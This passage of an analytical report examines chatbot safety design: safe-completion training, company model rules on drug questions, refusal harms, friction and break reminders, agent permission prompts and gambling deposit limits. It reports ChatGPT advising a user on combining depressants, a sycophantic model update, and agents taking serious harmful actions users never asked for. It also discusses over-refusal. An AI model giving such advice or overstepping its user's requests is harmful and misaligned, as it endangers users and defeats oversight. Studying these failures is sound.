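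ChatGPT used the language of harm reduction but not its method, which is to target a specific cause of harm. The main danger with depressants comes from combining them, so advice that helps someone combine them does not remove the cause.

### How safe completions work

In August 2025, about ten weeks after Nelson's death, OpenAI published an alternative to training models to refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains that earlier models were trained to either answer or refuse a request, largely based on the user's apparent intent. Small changes in wording could change the decision. The researchers asked o3, an OpenAI model trained this way, for the same technical details about igniting a firework compound in two ways. It fully answered the version that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that sounded more suspicious. Nelson's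 switch from "high dose" to "moderate amount" had a similar effect.

Safe-completion training judges the answer instead of the request. The model first studies examples of three kinds of response. It answers harmless questions fully, gives general guidance without operational detail when a subject is restricted, and declines when no part of the request is safe, with a brief reason and some alternatives. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, one score from 0 to 1 measures how helpful each answer is (*h*) and another measures how safe it is (*s*). The model's reward is their product:

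reward = *h* × *s*

Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as explaining a risk or suggesting a safer course. A severely unsafe answer has a safety score of zero, so it gets no reward however useful it is. A bare refusal is safe but unhelpful. If it scores 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, its reward is 0.1. A refusal that also explains what to do in an emergency might score 0.6 for helpfulness and get a reward of 0.6, so the model learns to give that kind of refusal instead.

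Multiplying the scores also allows the model to trade some safety for helpfulness. Suppose a more detailed answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness but only 0.7 for safety, because of a minor violation. Its combined score is 0.63, slightly higher than the safe answer's. A developer can prevent this for drug questions by treating any recommended amount of a dangerous combination as a severe violation, but this works only if the grader recognises the combination.

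Yuan and colleagues first tested the method in a controlled experiment on two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They then compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which had the new training but also differed from o3 in many other ways. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's safety policy, compared answers to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts on topics involving illicit behaviour.

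| Human reviewers' judgement | Trained to refuse | Trained for safe completions |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled experiment: answers rated safe | 87% | 90% |
| Controlled experiment: answer judged more helpful | 30% | 53% |
| o3 versus GPT-5 Thinking: answers rated safe | 85% | 90% |
| o3 versus GPT-5 Thinking: answer judged more helpful | 32% | 56% |

Automated graders also scored answers to about 9,000 safety-related prompts. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points for dual-use requests (those that could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose) and 10 points for malicious ones. On a separate set of 620 prompts about biological risks, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

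The controlled experiment is better evidence of the training's effect, and its results were more modest. Safety improved on dual-use requests and stayed about the same on benign and malicious ones overall. It fell slightly on malicious requests about illicit activity, though the researchers think the additional failures were probably minor.

Part of the gain in helpfulness comes from the scoring scale, because the automated graders gave a hard refusal the lowest of four scores and almost any relevant safety advice would score higher. The human reviewers' preferences are more convincing, although OpenAI organised that test as well. All the graders judged single answers, so the results don't show whether a model stays safe over months of conversation. Yuan and colleagues report no separate result for people asking about their own drug use.

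More helpful answers could attract more dangerous questions. In the production comparison, the share of answers that human reviewers considered unsafe fell from 15% to 10%. By the break-even formula, a 50% increase in dangerous questions would cancel that gain if each unsafe answer did as much harm as before. It would probably take a larger increase, because the share of answers rated clearly unsafe fell further, by half.

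A developer can also make a firm refusal more useful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) presents a method for steering a model so that it still refuses but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives. This approach suits requests where even a general answer would help someone do harm.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to do

The October edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets rules for how the company's models should behave, tells them to answer dual-use questions with neutral facts and to leave out step-by-step instructions and calculations that could increase the risk. OpenAI had adopted safe completion as its refusal style a month earlier, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

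Intent still matters under these rules. A model may calculate the volume of a spherical bomb for someone who asks, because this is ordinary geometry, but it should refuse if the person says they want to build one. When intent is unclear, the model should assume it is good, and it should never decide whether to help by questioning users about their intentions. It can still ask someone who asks about a drug what else they have taken, because the answer affects their safety whatever their motives.

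OpenAI also rejects harmful content "even with a disclaimer". Its example is a recruitment pamphlet for a terrorist group that follows a statement disowning the group. The same reasoning applies to a warning about a drug combination followed by instructions for taking it. For medical questions, the model should offer information without definitive advice and recommend professional help where appropriate.

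In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17. Under these, models should refuse to take part in substance misuse or help conceal it, and should offer safer alternatives and encourage teenagers to involve a trusted adult. Nelson was 18 when he first asked about kratom, so these rules would not have covered him. The latest update, in August 2026, mainly dealt with teenagers' relationships with chatbots, false premises and the limits of what models can do.

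Anthropic leaves more to the model's judgement. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), it says it wants its model, Claude, to have the values and knowledge to act well. It expects Claude to take care when helping with minor crimes that harm only the user, such as "mild drug use", and to weigh the costs and benefits of answering. Anthropic also considers excessive caution a real risk and writes that unhelpfulness is "never trivially" safe. This discretion lets Claude treat an experienced user's question about overdose signs differently from a request for help getting more intoxicated, but it also makes Claude's answers harder to predict.

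These documents state how the companies want their models to behave, but the models don't always comply. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully reflect the specification. *SpecEval* (2025), which evaluates models against such documents, cites the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 as an example of the gap. SFGATE found that OpenAI's rules should have prevented much of the advice Nelson received.

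### Pharmacist duties and five design principles

American courts have dealt with a similar problem in pharmacies, where people rely on drug information from someone who is not their doctor. Four state cases are especially relevant:

- In *Riff v. Morgan Pharmacy* (1986), a Pennsylvania court held that a pharmacist should have acted when a prescription gave no maximum dose. The jury assigned the pharmacy 65% of the fault.
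- In *Hooks SuperX v. McLaughlin* (1994), the Indiana Supreme Court held that a pharmacist must stop refilling a prescription for a dangerous drug when the customer is using it unreasonably fast.
- In *Happel v. Wal-Mart* (2002), the Illinois Supreme Court recognised a duty to warn a customer about a drug when the pharmacy already knew of her allergy. The pharmacist had overridden a computer alert.
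- In *Cottam v. CVS Pharmacy* (2002), the highest court in Massachusetts held that a pharmacy that took on the job of listing side effects had to do it completely. CVS had left out a significant one.

A 2026 legal proposal would extend these duties to chatbots. *Cottam* is the closest match to the Nelson case, because a partial warning can mislead someone more than silence would. The proposal sets out five principles for design:

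1. Refuse narrowly, by declining to help with dose increases and known dangerous combinations while continuing to help with everything else.
2. Give accurate information about interactions, signs of overdose and safer use.
3. Warn people without judging them, and direct them to care.
4. Keep only the data that immediate safety requires.
5. Be open about the assistant's limits, including that it is an AI and may be wrong.

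An assistant following these principles could explain how to use naloxone or fentanyl test strips, but not where to buy illegal drugs, how to make them or how to avoid the police. It would have refused to suggest a Xanax dose to Nelson and told him that his nausea might need medical attention. These principles are workable and clearer than a general instruction to be careful.

The comparison with pharmacists is weaker in other respects. A pharmacist can keep the drug behind the counter and usually has a record of the patient's other prescriptions. A chatbot can't withhold pills that a user already has, and its only information about the user is what they type. It therefore has more reason than a pharmacist to ask questions and to treat its information as incomplete.

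The duty to notice escalating use also conflicts with keeping little data. The danger to Nelson grew over 18 months and many separate chats, so an assistant that forgot each one would have missed the pattern. But people often ask a chatbot about drugs because they don't want a record of their use. As a compromise, the assistant could store a short safety note, such as "recent sedative overdose", that the user can see and delete. Someone determined to avoid warnings could delete it, but that risk may be acceptable for the sake of privacy.

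The proposal's legal arguments are also in tension. It relies on *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) to hold companies responsible for bad drug advice. In that case, a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims over a chatbot to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat its output as protected speech. The proposal also relies on *Conant v. Walters* (2002), which protected doctors' freedom to recommend marijuana, to defend good advice. But a court that did not regard chatbot output as speech would have no obvious reason to extend a doctor's free-speech rights to it.

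The main factual claim is that refusals send people to worse sources, such as online forums and badly informed friends. This is plausible because young people do rely on peers and social media for sensitive health information. But according to the proposal itself, no published study has measured how often leading chatbots refuse drug questions, where users go afterwards or whether they fare better or worse. The displacement formula given earlier requires those figures. In Nelson's case, the worse source was ChatGPT itself, which he eventually went back to after its first refusal.

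The proposal also overstates the public-health evidence. It says research consistently shows that services such as supervised consumption sites reduce deaths, but the best review found the evidence on those sites inconclusive. More importantly, these services provide equipment or trained staff as well as information. A chatbot is closer to the education and counselling programmes, whose effects on needle sharing were weak or inconsistent. The success of needle exchange therefore doesn't show that good drug information will help, though it may, particularly for someone who doesn't know that two substances interact.

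### Harm from an abrupt refusal

A refusal may also hurt the person who receives it. Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, propose the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for the distress a chatbot causes when a safety rule suddenly cuts off an emotional conversation. Someone who has just disclosed a trauma might feel rejected or ashamed and be less willing to seek help again. The article draws on attachment theory and therapists' experience of broken trust with clients.

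Ni and Yang acknowledge that their argument is conceptual. Their main illustration is an anonymous social media post by a user who felt helpless after a safety warning interrupted a supportive chat. One post can show that such distress occurs, but not how common it is or whether it leads to further harm. The number of people exposed could still be large. Ni and Yang cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent. With the 700 million weekly users ChatGPT had in July 2025, that would be about a million people a week.

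One proposal is to replace abrupt refusals with a gradual process. The assistant would explain its limits before a crisis arises. If it later had to withhold something, it would acknowledge the user's feelings, explain the rule in plain language and offer a choice of safe next steps, such as drafting a message to a friend or planning a call to a helpline. It would also say that the limit comes from its design, not from anything the user did wrong.

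Most of this would take little effort and is worth testing, but two parts need care. A person whose breathing is slowing needs an emergency number in the first line, before any discussion of feelings. Some of the sample dialogue could also deepen dependence. The chatbot talks about taking a step "together" and looks forward to the user coming back, which is what a company trying to increase engagement might write. An assistant can refuse kindly without presenting itself as a partner. Ending the whole conversation, rather than refusing one request, removes the chance to offer anything safer.

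### Tests of drug and health advice

Researchers have published few tests of chatbots' answers to drug questions. Filter's *Harm Reduction Without Humans?* describes a 2024 study that used questions from Reddit forums for people recovering from addiction. Clinicians often rated the AI answers as warm and high in quality, yet some answers endorsed detoxing at home when the person needed medical supervision, gave incorrect helplines or failed to respond properly to suicidal thoughts. Brenda Curtis, one of the researchers, warned that answers can seem compassionate and clinically informed while containing critical errors. A test that measures only whether people like an answer would therefore miss these errors, as OpenAI's user ratings missed sycophancy.

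Scores for more recent models come from broader tests. In OpenAI's health evaluation, the model Nelson used scored 32% on realistic conversations and 0% on hard ones, according to SFGATE. A newer model still scored below 70% on the realistic conversations in August 2025. Graders marked the answers on several criteria, so a score of 32% doesn't mean 68% of the answers were dangerous. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

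Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* reports both missed dangers and unnecessary refusals, which is more informative than reporting only one. Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 responded appropriately to between 98.6% and 99.3% of requests involving clear risk, and refused at most 0.075% of benign requests. Anthropic has since released newer models, and the scores don't show whether Claude would recognise a dangerous drug combination. Even a 1% failure rate would produce 10,000 inappropriate answers in a million risky requests.

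A useful drug-safety test would reproduce how the safeguards failed in Nelson's case. The simulated user would reword a refused question, ask the assistant to leave out the dangers and return to the subject after hours of friendly chat. In some tests, the user would also have taken a third substance and would mention it only if asked. Toxicologists could record whether the assistant recommended anything unsafe, whether it gave the right emergency advice and how often it refused a harmless question.

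### Drugbot

Drugbot is a chatbot built for harm reduction. Filter reports that the British charity Cranstoun and the digital health company Substancy began developing it in 2023. Only professionals could use it until a public version was released that December. It is meant for people who avoid ordinary services because of stigma, distance or opening hours, and who may find it easier to ask a machine their first question.

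Drugbot avoids questions about buying or making drugs, and it doesn't independently recommend medicines or guide people through medical detox. If someone's messages suggest a risk of overdose, a wound or a first injection, it is designed to steer them towards human help. Paige Hoe of Cranstoun calls Drugbot "the doorway, not the destination". After users asked for easier access to local support, the developers added a tool for finding nearby services.

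This gives Drugbot a link to care, as in successful harm-reduction programmes, but Filter's article provides no figures on whether the bot's users reach a service or have fewer overdoses. Lana Durjava of the International Network of People Who Use Drugs told the magazine that such tools also need human supervision, because general advice can miss a person's particular circumstances.

A company could build a similar mode into a general assistant, with vetted information and stricter limits that apply when someone asks about drugs. This mode would be harder to confine to drug questions than a separate service. Nelson used the same chatbot for homework, arguments with a friend and questions about his antidepressant, so a drug-safety mode would have had to detect when one of those conversations had turned into a question about an overdose.

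## Adding friction: delays, extra steps and break reminders

Even an assistant that answers well is easy to overuse, because getting another reply takes only a few seconds of typing. Friction adds a little time or effort but leaves the user free to continue. Studies of gambling sites and chatbots show that friction can change behavior in the short term. There is much less evidence of lasting effects, and data from a coding agent suggest that people soon approve repeated prompts without reading them.

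### How friction works

Some friction interrupts a habit. People often open an app without having decided to, and a short pause gives them a chance to notice what they are doing. Friction can also make it harder to continue, so that people go on only if the next answer seems worth the effort. It can also remind people of a goal. Lyngs and colleagues (2020) tested a Facebook extension that asked people why they had opened the site and repeatedly showed them their answer until they dismissed it. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) reports that such tools reduced distraction and mindless scrolling but also annoyed people.

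The right kind of friction depends on why someone is using the assistant. A pause could help an office worker who opens a chatbot whenever a meeting gets dull. It would probably do little for the 45-year-old man described earlier, who sits down each evening intending to talk about his divorce. Asking him what he wants from the conversation might help more.

### Six chatbot designs

Chen and Gero collected 73 friction designs from 24 recent papers and found three main mechanisms. Some designs have users contribute, for instance by explaining a piece of AI-written code before they can use it. Some restrict access by delaying or hiding content. Others reshape the output, for instance into an outline of a program instead of finished code.

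They then built two chatbot designs for each mechanism. They rejected several ideas that only got in the way, such as shaking the text or capitalising letters at random. They also dropped long waits before each reply, because these could feel like a punishment in a conversation of short turns.

In the experiment, 24 adults wrote with each of the six designs, with an ordinary chatbot and without AI, in varying order. Each time they wrote 50 to 80 words on a question such as whether nuclear power should meet future energy needs. They rated their workload and how strongly they felt that the writing was their own. After an interview and 50 simple sums to clear their short-term memory, they tried to reproduce what they had written. The table shows the average change from the ordinary chatbot's scores, which were 2.00 out of 5 for ownership and 0.38 out of 1 for recall.

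| Design | Mechanism | What the user faced | Workload | Ownership | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think Multiplier | Contribute | Prompts of at least 20 words, with replies about half as long as the prompt | +5.73 | +1.92 | +0.23 |
| User Echo | Contribute | Drafting an answer before the model replied | +2.13 | +1.04 | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Hold Reveal | Restrict access | Holding down four keys to see the reply | +4.55 | +1.00 | +0.23 |
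| Timer Lockout | Restrict access | Seeing the reply for 15 seconds at a time | +5.65 | +1.21 | +0.29 |
| Less is More | Reshape output | One sentence per reply | +4.56 | +1.38 | +0.21 |
| Elenchus | Reshape output | Questions instead of answers | +5.59 | +2.25 | +0.40 |
| No AI | – | Writing alone | +3.44 | +2.71 | +0.50 |

All six designs increased people's workload and sense of ownership. The task took an average of 3.15 minutes with the ordinary chatbot and between two and three and a half minutes longer with the six designs.

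Writing alone was faster than all six friction designs and less work than five of them. It also produced the strongest sense of ownership and the best recall. Someone who mainly wants to remember an argument may therefore do better to write without a chatbot than to use a deliberately awkward one. But Chen and Gero did not measure the quality of the writing, which the AI may have improved.

A second test measured memory by asking participants to pick out a sentence they had written from four options, one of them a close paraphrase. They chose correctly 63% of the time after using the ordinary chatbot. Only Less is More and Elenchus significantly improved on this, by 38 and 33 percentage points. Neither design supplied a finished paragraph, so participants had to put the answer together themselves. User Echo made them think first but then gave them polished text they could adopt, which may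 explain why it improved recall so little.

Participants also changed how they worked. With Less is More, they sent about six prompts per task, compared with two with the ordinary chatbot, and some built up an answer from a thesis, a claim and then evidence. With the designs that hid the reply, they asked for shorter answers or gave up on the model. One said of Timer Lockout, "I just wrote it myself." Giving up on the model is a success if the designer wants people to use an assistant less, but other participants became so busy recovering the hidden text that they lost track of their ideas.

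Some people got around the friction. One participant met Think Multiplier's word count by typing strings of single letters, and another pasted the model's earlier replies into new prompts. Others objected that the friction came at the wrong time. A participant who already knew what to argue wanted supporting facts from Elenchus but got more questions. Many wanted to switch between questions and direct help. ChatGPT already offers this kind of choice with Study Mode, which guides students through a problem step by step.

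The experiment was small, and each participant used each design for only a few minutes. It did not measure dependence, harm or what happens once the novelty wears off. A stronger sense of ownership is not always good, either. Someone who writes an unfair letter to his brother in his own words may be less willing to reconsider it than if a chatbot had written it for him.

### Delay screens on phones

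When someone opens an app, a delay screen makes them wait or do something before they can continue. Haliburton and colleagues (2024) studied several versions in everyday phone use. One showed a breathing animation, another a blank screen, and a third the user's face through the front camera. Others required people to follow a moving dot with a finger or rotate the phone three times.

Chen and Gero cite this study as evidence that delays can support more intentional use and a greater sense of control. Neither necessarily means less use, let alone less harm. Someone might wait out the animation, feel more in control and still scroll for just as long.

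A delay screen appears before a session, when stopping is easiest, and it can reach people who open an assistant many times a day for short chats. But these people would also see it most often, so they would have the most practice at ignoring it. A delay could be dangerous on a general assistant, because someone may be opening it to ask what to do about an overdose. The assistant could instead accept questions immediately and delay only when the user tries to resume an old casual chat.

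### Break reminders in ChatGPT and Claude

ChatGPT's break reminder is a small box that appears during long sessions. The version OpenAI showed in August 2025 had a note that the user had been chatting for a while, followed by the question "is this a good time for a break?" It had two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful".

OpenAI's break reminder has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", and neither clearly means "stop". The second looks like a rating, so a user who wants a break has to work out that they should close the app. A button labelled "Stop for now" would make leaving as easy as staying. OpenAI said it would adjust the reminders so that they "feel natural and helpful", which is a different goal from getting people to take breaks.

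In July, OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) announced more frequent reminders for teenagers who spend a long time in ChatGPT. The reminders became part of a separate teenage version in August and appear after 90 minutes of use within a three-hour period, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026). None of OpenAI's announcements reports whether the reminders shortened sessions or reduced use. The company could find out by withholding them from a random group of adult users and comparing how long each group chats.

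Reminders based on long sessions can reach only a small share of users. Teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours straight, according to OpenAI figures in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The 90-minute reminder has a lower threshold, so it will reach somewhat more of them. The small share may not be a problem if the heaviest users suffer most of the harm.

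But session length may be a poor sign of dependence. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults' views of AI dependence, found that how often people used chatbots and how their use had changed over time seemed more informative. Participants who felt dependent reported using chatbots several times a day. Suppose a student opens ChatGPT 30 times, spread between breakfast and midnight, for three minutes each time. She uses it for 90 minutes that day, but she gets no reminder because the reminder requires 90 minutes of use within three hours.

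Claude instead counts a user's total time in a day. Anthropic's *Set break reminders and quiet hours* describes an optional reminder that appears when that total reaches an amount the user chooses. The user can then stop, snooze the reminder or dismiss it. Users can also set quiet hours, when Claude reminds them that they set the time aside for something else but lets them click "Continue". If the student turned on a 60-minute reminder, she would see it after her twentieth visit. The weakness is that she has to turn it on, and people who don't think they have a problem probably won't.

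### What gambling pop-ups achieve

Gambling websites have used similar messages for years, and researchers have tested them much more thoroughly. *The Effects of Responsible Gambling Pop-Up Messages on Gambling Behaviors and Cognitions* (Bjørseth, Simensen and colleagues, 2021) combined 18 papers on messages that interrupt play. Some messages told gamblers how long they had played or how much they had spent, some corrected false beliefs about luck, and some asked them whether they were still in control.

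The researchers measured effects with Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. The pop-ups had an effect of about 0.51 on behaviour, such as how much people bet or how many games they played, and 0.41 on cognition, such as keeping track of spending or believing that a win was due. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect. If results follow a bell curve, about 69% of people who see no pop-up gamble more than the average person who sees one.

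That sounds impressive, but most of the experiments took place in laboratories, often with students. Results from real gambling show how little a medium or even a large effect can mean in practice:

- On one gambling site, 45 of 4,205 sessions ended when players saw a message that they had played 1,000 slot games. Before the site introduced the message, 5 of 4,220 sessions had ended at that point.
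- In another study, 169 of 11,878 sessions ended after an improved message, compared with 75 of 11,232 after a simple one. The improved message added that few people play so long, that playing longer doesn't improve the odds, and that a break often helps.
- In a third, gamblers who saw a strong message played 15.8 spins and bet $17.70 on average, compared with 18.1 spins and $24.90 in the control group.

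The first message made players about nine times as likely to stop, and Bjørseth and colleagues list it among the studies with standardised effects above 1.0. But very few players stopped without the message, so even after a ninefold increase about 99% carried on. A company that reported only the standardised effect or the ratio would make its reminder sound much more effective than it was.

Messages with large effects tended to mention the person's own behaviour, such as reaching a limit they had set, while those with no effect were more general. ChatGPT's reminder resembles the simple gambling message because it mentions a long session but gives no further reason to stop. A message such as "You planned to be in bed by 11, and it is 11:40" would be more personal, if the user had chosen to share that plan.

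Suppose a chatbot reminder worked as well as the first gambling message and ended 1% of the sessions in which it appeared. If a typical session lasted two hours and the reminder came after 90 minutes, each person who stopped would save half an hour, or a quarter of the session. Total time in those sessions would fall by only 0.25%. The reminder may still be worth adding, since it costs almost nothing and would end 10,000 of every million long sessions, but its effect is far too small to make up for a sycophantic model.

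The gambling research also doesn't show whether the effect lasts. Only two of the papers followed people afterwards, for one and two weeks, and Bjørseth and colleagues call for research on whether gamblers get used to the warnings. They also found too few studies of problem gamblers, the people at greatest risk, to assess how well pop-ups work for them. The ninefold difference on the first site is hard to dismiss, but the before-and-after comparison had no control group, so something else might have changed when the message appeared.

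### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises a February 2026 opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo. They argue that laws requiring chatbots to keep reminding users that the chatbot is not human are mistaken, because people in relationships with chatbots generally know this already and become attached anyway.

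Reminding users that a chatbot is not a person might even strengthen their attachment to it. People often confide in a chatbot because they think a machine won't judge them or gossip, and confiding tends to make them feel closer to it. An isolated person may find it painful to hear that their only source of support is not a person. The most serious worry is that a reminder could encourage suicidal thoughts in someone who wants to join the chatbot in its own "reality". A young person who died by suicide expressed this wish in a final message.

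Laestadius and Campos-Castillo don't present an experiment in which reminders caused harm, and a single death can't show how often such harm would occur. Their claim that reminders don't reduce attachment has better support. Reminders may still help people who are actually confused, such as young children or people developing delusions.

The two researchers want studies of when to send the reminders and when to pause them, but they don't want to abolish them. A reminder during a chat about holiday plans probably does no harm, but the same reminder could hurt a user who has just written that nobody else cares about her. Break reminders on a fixed schedule have the same flaw, because their timing doesn't depend on what the user has written.

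### Why people stop reading permission requests

Friction for AI agents is usually a request for permission. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask before it runs a command on the user's computer. The user can then stop it from deleting files or sending private data elsewhere.

Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Even users who read every request would approve most of them, because most commands are harmless. But when Claude presents a whole plan, users reject it 39% of the time. Plans appear less often, and they contain choices that a programmer is likely to have opinions about.

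Anthropic also reports a more direct test. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

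Fatigue explains only part of this failure, because more than four in five testers missed the danger even near the start. Mistakes in the test environment also had no consequences for them, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own files. And those who got through 50 requests may have clicked quickly from the beginning. Still, the results are poor enough that a developer shouldn't treat a click as evidence of human oversight.

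People stop reading approval prompts because dangerous requests are rare and checking takes time. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and each takes ten seconds to check, a careful programmer would spend nearly three hours reading harmless commands for every dangerous one she caught. Each approval that turns out fine also gives her another reason to approve the next, so she ends up automatically approving a prompt that was meant to interrupt automatic behaviour.

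Many users remove the friction. Anthropic found that 62% had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Frequent prompts can therefore protect people less than occasional ones, because some users respond by turning all prompts off.

Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, uses a classifier to check each action and block those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the study (89%) and missed 116, while the human testers missed 910. If those rates held in real work, people would have to run nearly eight times as many dangerous commands with auto mode as with human review before more got through. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more code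 changes, a much smaller increase.

These figures come from Anthropic, which wants people to use the product. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user did not explicitly ask for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

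### A procedure for adding friction

Suppose a developer is building an assistant that can write and send messages. It wants to stop the man in the divorce example from sending his former wife something cruel late at night. It could work through five steps:

1. Choose the moment. Friction should come just before the step that does the damage, which here is sending the message. A reminder after 90 minutes of chatting might come too late or have nothing to do with it. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes two features that follow this principle. One steers teenagers towards Study Mode when they seem to be taking a shortcut with homework, and the other warns them before they share private images. OpenAI has not reported how well either works.

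2. Direct the effort to the task. Making the man hold down four keys would slow him down without helping him think. The assistant could instead ask how his former wife would describe the argument, and then use his answer to revise the draft. Unlike a break reminder, this might also protect her. It remains untested, and a sycophantic model could still turn his answer into another reason why he is right.

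3. Make it rare. The assistant shouldn't question him about a message that confirms when he will collect the children. In OpenAI's own illustration of its image warning, the teenager is sharing a photo of handwritten maths notes. If most warnings concern pictures like that, teenagers will learn to dismiss them before one matters. A classifier can help by screening out routine cases. If it picks 10 commands out of 1,000 for a person to review and one of them is dangerous, the reviewer will find a real problem in one request out of 10.

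4. Vary it by risk. A message that the man can easily correct needs no friction, while an angry one might justify a question and a ten-minute delay during which he can cancel it. The assistant should refuse to send a threat of violence however many times he confirms it. Friction should also disappear when speed matters, so a request to contact an ambulance or a crisis line should go through at once.

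5. Watch for automatic dismissal. The developer should record how long people take to respond, whether they get faster with repetition and how often they change or cancel the message. If nearly everyone clicks "send" within a second, making the box larger or showing it more often is unlikely to help. New Zealand requires gambling machines to interrupt play at irregular intervals of no more than 30 minutes, and unpredictable timing may make a prompt harder to ignore. The developer could also copy Anthropic's test by occasionally showing paid testers a message that nobody should approve. If they approve it anyway, the developer should replace the prompt with an automatic check or a block.

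## Setting default limits on time, spending and permissions

Break reminders and permission requests interrupt people repeatedly, and many learn to click past them. A default limit requires at most one decision, because it applies until somebody changes it. The best evidence on default limits comes from online gambling. The way a site presents a deposit limit strongly affects the limit people choose, but trials have not shown that choosing a lower one makes them deposit or lose less. Stricter limits, which users can't lift on their own, appear to have reduced large gambling deposits in the Netherlands and video gaming by Chinese teenagers, though some of the activity moved elsewhere.

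### Why people follow defaults

The simplest reason people keep default limits is that changing a setting takes effort. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Can spending limits in a banking app support safer gambling?* (2023) reports an experiment in which 6,049 British gamblers used a mock banking app. When the app suggested a monthly gambling limit of £30, about a third of people kept that figure, and the average limit was about £91, compared with £123 without a suggestion.

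Seeing a number on the screen also shifts people's choices towards it, even when the number is irrelevant. This effect, which psychologists call anchoring, may explain why the £30 suggestion can affect people who reject it, and why a menu of very large amounts can lead people to set higher limits.

People may also read a default as advice. The mock app made the advice explicit for anyone who asked for details, explaining that £30 was 1% of median household income and that spending 1% of one's income carries a lower risk of harm. But implied advice can mislead. Someone who chats with an assistant for 20 minutes a day might take a two-hour default to mean that two hours is normal.

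A voluntary limit exists only if the user sets one. In an opt-out system, the company either applies a cap that the user can change or requires every user to set or decline one. Users cannot lift a fixed limit without someone else's agreement, and some fixed limits cannot be lifted at all.

### The bet365 trial

In early 2020, customers of the British gambling company bet365 who wanted to cap their deposits chose from a menu that went up to £100,000. The Behavioural Insights Team randomly assigned 45,000 customers without limits to see this menu, a menu that stopped at £250, or an empty box in which they could type their own figure. It invited all of them to set a limit, and 1,731 (4%) did.

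| Page | Median daily limit | Average deposits over 30 days, all customers assigned to the page |
|---|---|---|
| Menu up to £100,000 | £14.30 | £399 |
| Menu up to £250 | £8.30 | £423 |
| Empty box | £7.10 | £402 |

The median limit was equivalent to £100 a week with the ordinary menu and £50 a week with the empty box. After reducing the influence of a few very large limits, the researchers estimated that both new pages lowered limits by about 45%.

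The effect on deposits was much less clear. Among customers who set limits, deposits were an estimated 4.4% lower with the shorter menu and 18% lower with the empty box, but neither difference was statistically significant. Deposits did not fall overall when customers who set no limit were included. A benefit would have been hard to detect in that larger group, because a saving of £85 for 4% of customers averages out at about £3.40 per customer.

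Many of the lower limits may also have been too high to reduce spending. The median customer in the trial deposited £100 over 30 days, while a limit of £50 a week allows more than £200. People who set limits gambled more than average, though, so some of them would have reached that limit.

Britain's gambling regulator, the Gambling Commission, has nonetheless required companies since 31 October 2025 to offer the empty box and to prompt customers to set a limit before their first deposit. Customers who don't want a limit must opt out, according to *Deposit limits redefined* by the law firm Bird & Bird. The timing of the prompt may matter as much as the box. About half of bet365's new customers set a limit when they signed up, compared with 4% of the existing customers in the trial.

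### Pre-set amounts and opt-out rules

A later Behavioural Insights Team experiment tested a default gambling limit on 2,114 British adults. With a £50 default, the average limit participants set was £62 when the figure was easy to change and £57 when changing it took an extra step. Participants who had to type a figure with no default set an average of £80. When setting a limit was optional, those who set one averaged £77. About seven in ten participants in the default groups said a limit would make them feel more secure when gambling.

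Participants made hypothetical choices, so the experiment measured a default's effect on the limits people set but not on how much they lose. It also capped every limit at £500. On real British sites, about one account in five has a deposit limit, and more than a third of those limits exceed £50,000.

From May 2019, an Australian rule required betting sites to make customers either set a deposit limit or opt out. A University of Sydney study examined 39,853 accounts on six sites over the financial year in which the rule began. On the one site that didn't already have a similar policy, the number of limits customers set rose from 4 a month to 187. The rise is too large to dismiss, but the study ended soon after the change, and the figure counts limits rather than losses.

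Over the year, 83% of the customers used no limit, time-out or self-exclusion. About a quarter of those who set deposit limits later raised or removed them, even though they had to wait two weeks to do so.

### Asking people to set a limit

Messages encouraging people to set limits are much less effective than making the choice compulsory. Heirene and Gainsbury (2021), in *Encouraging and evaluating limit-setting among on-line gamblers*, tested emails and account notifications on 26,560 customers of four Australian betting sites. Within five days, 0.71% of those who received a message had set a deposit limit, compared with 0.08% of those who did not, or roughly one extra limit for every 160 people messaged. Stressing the benefits to the customer or to other people worked no better than describing the tool.

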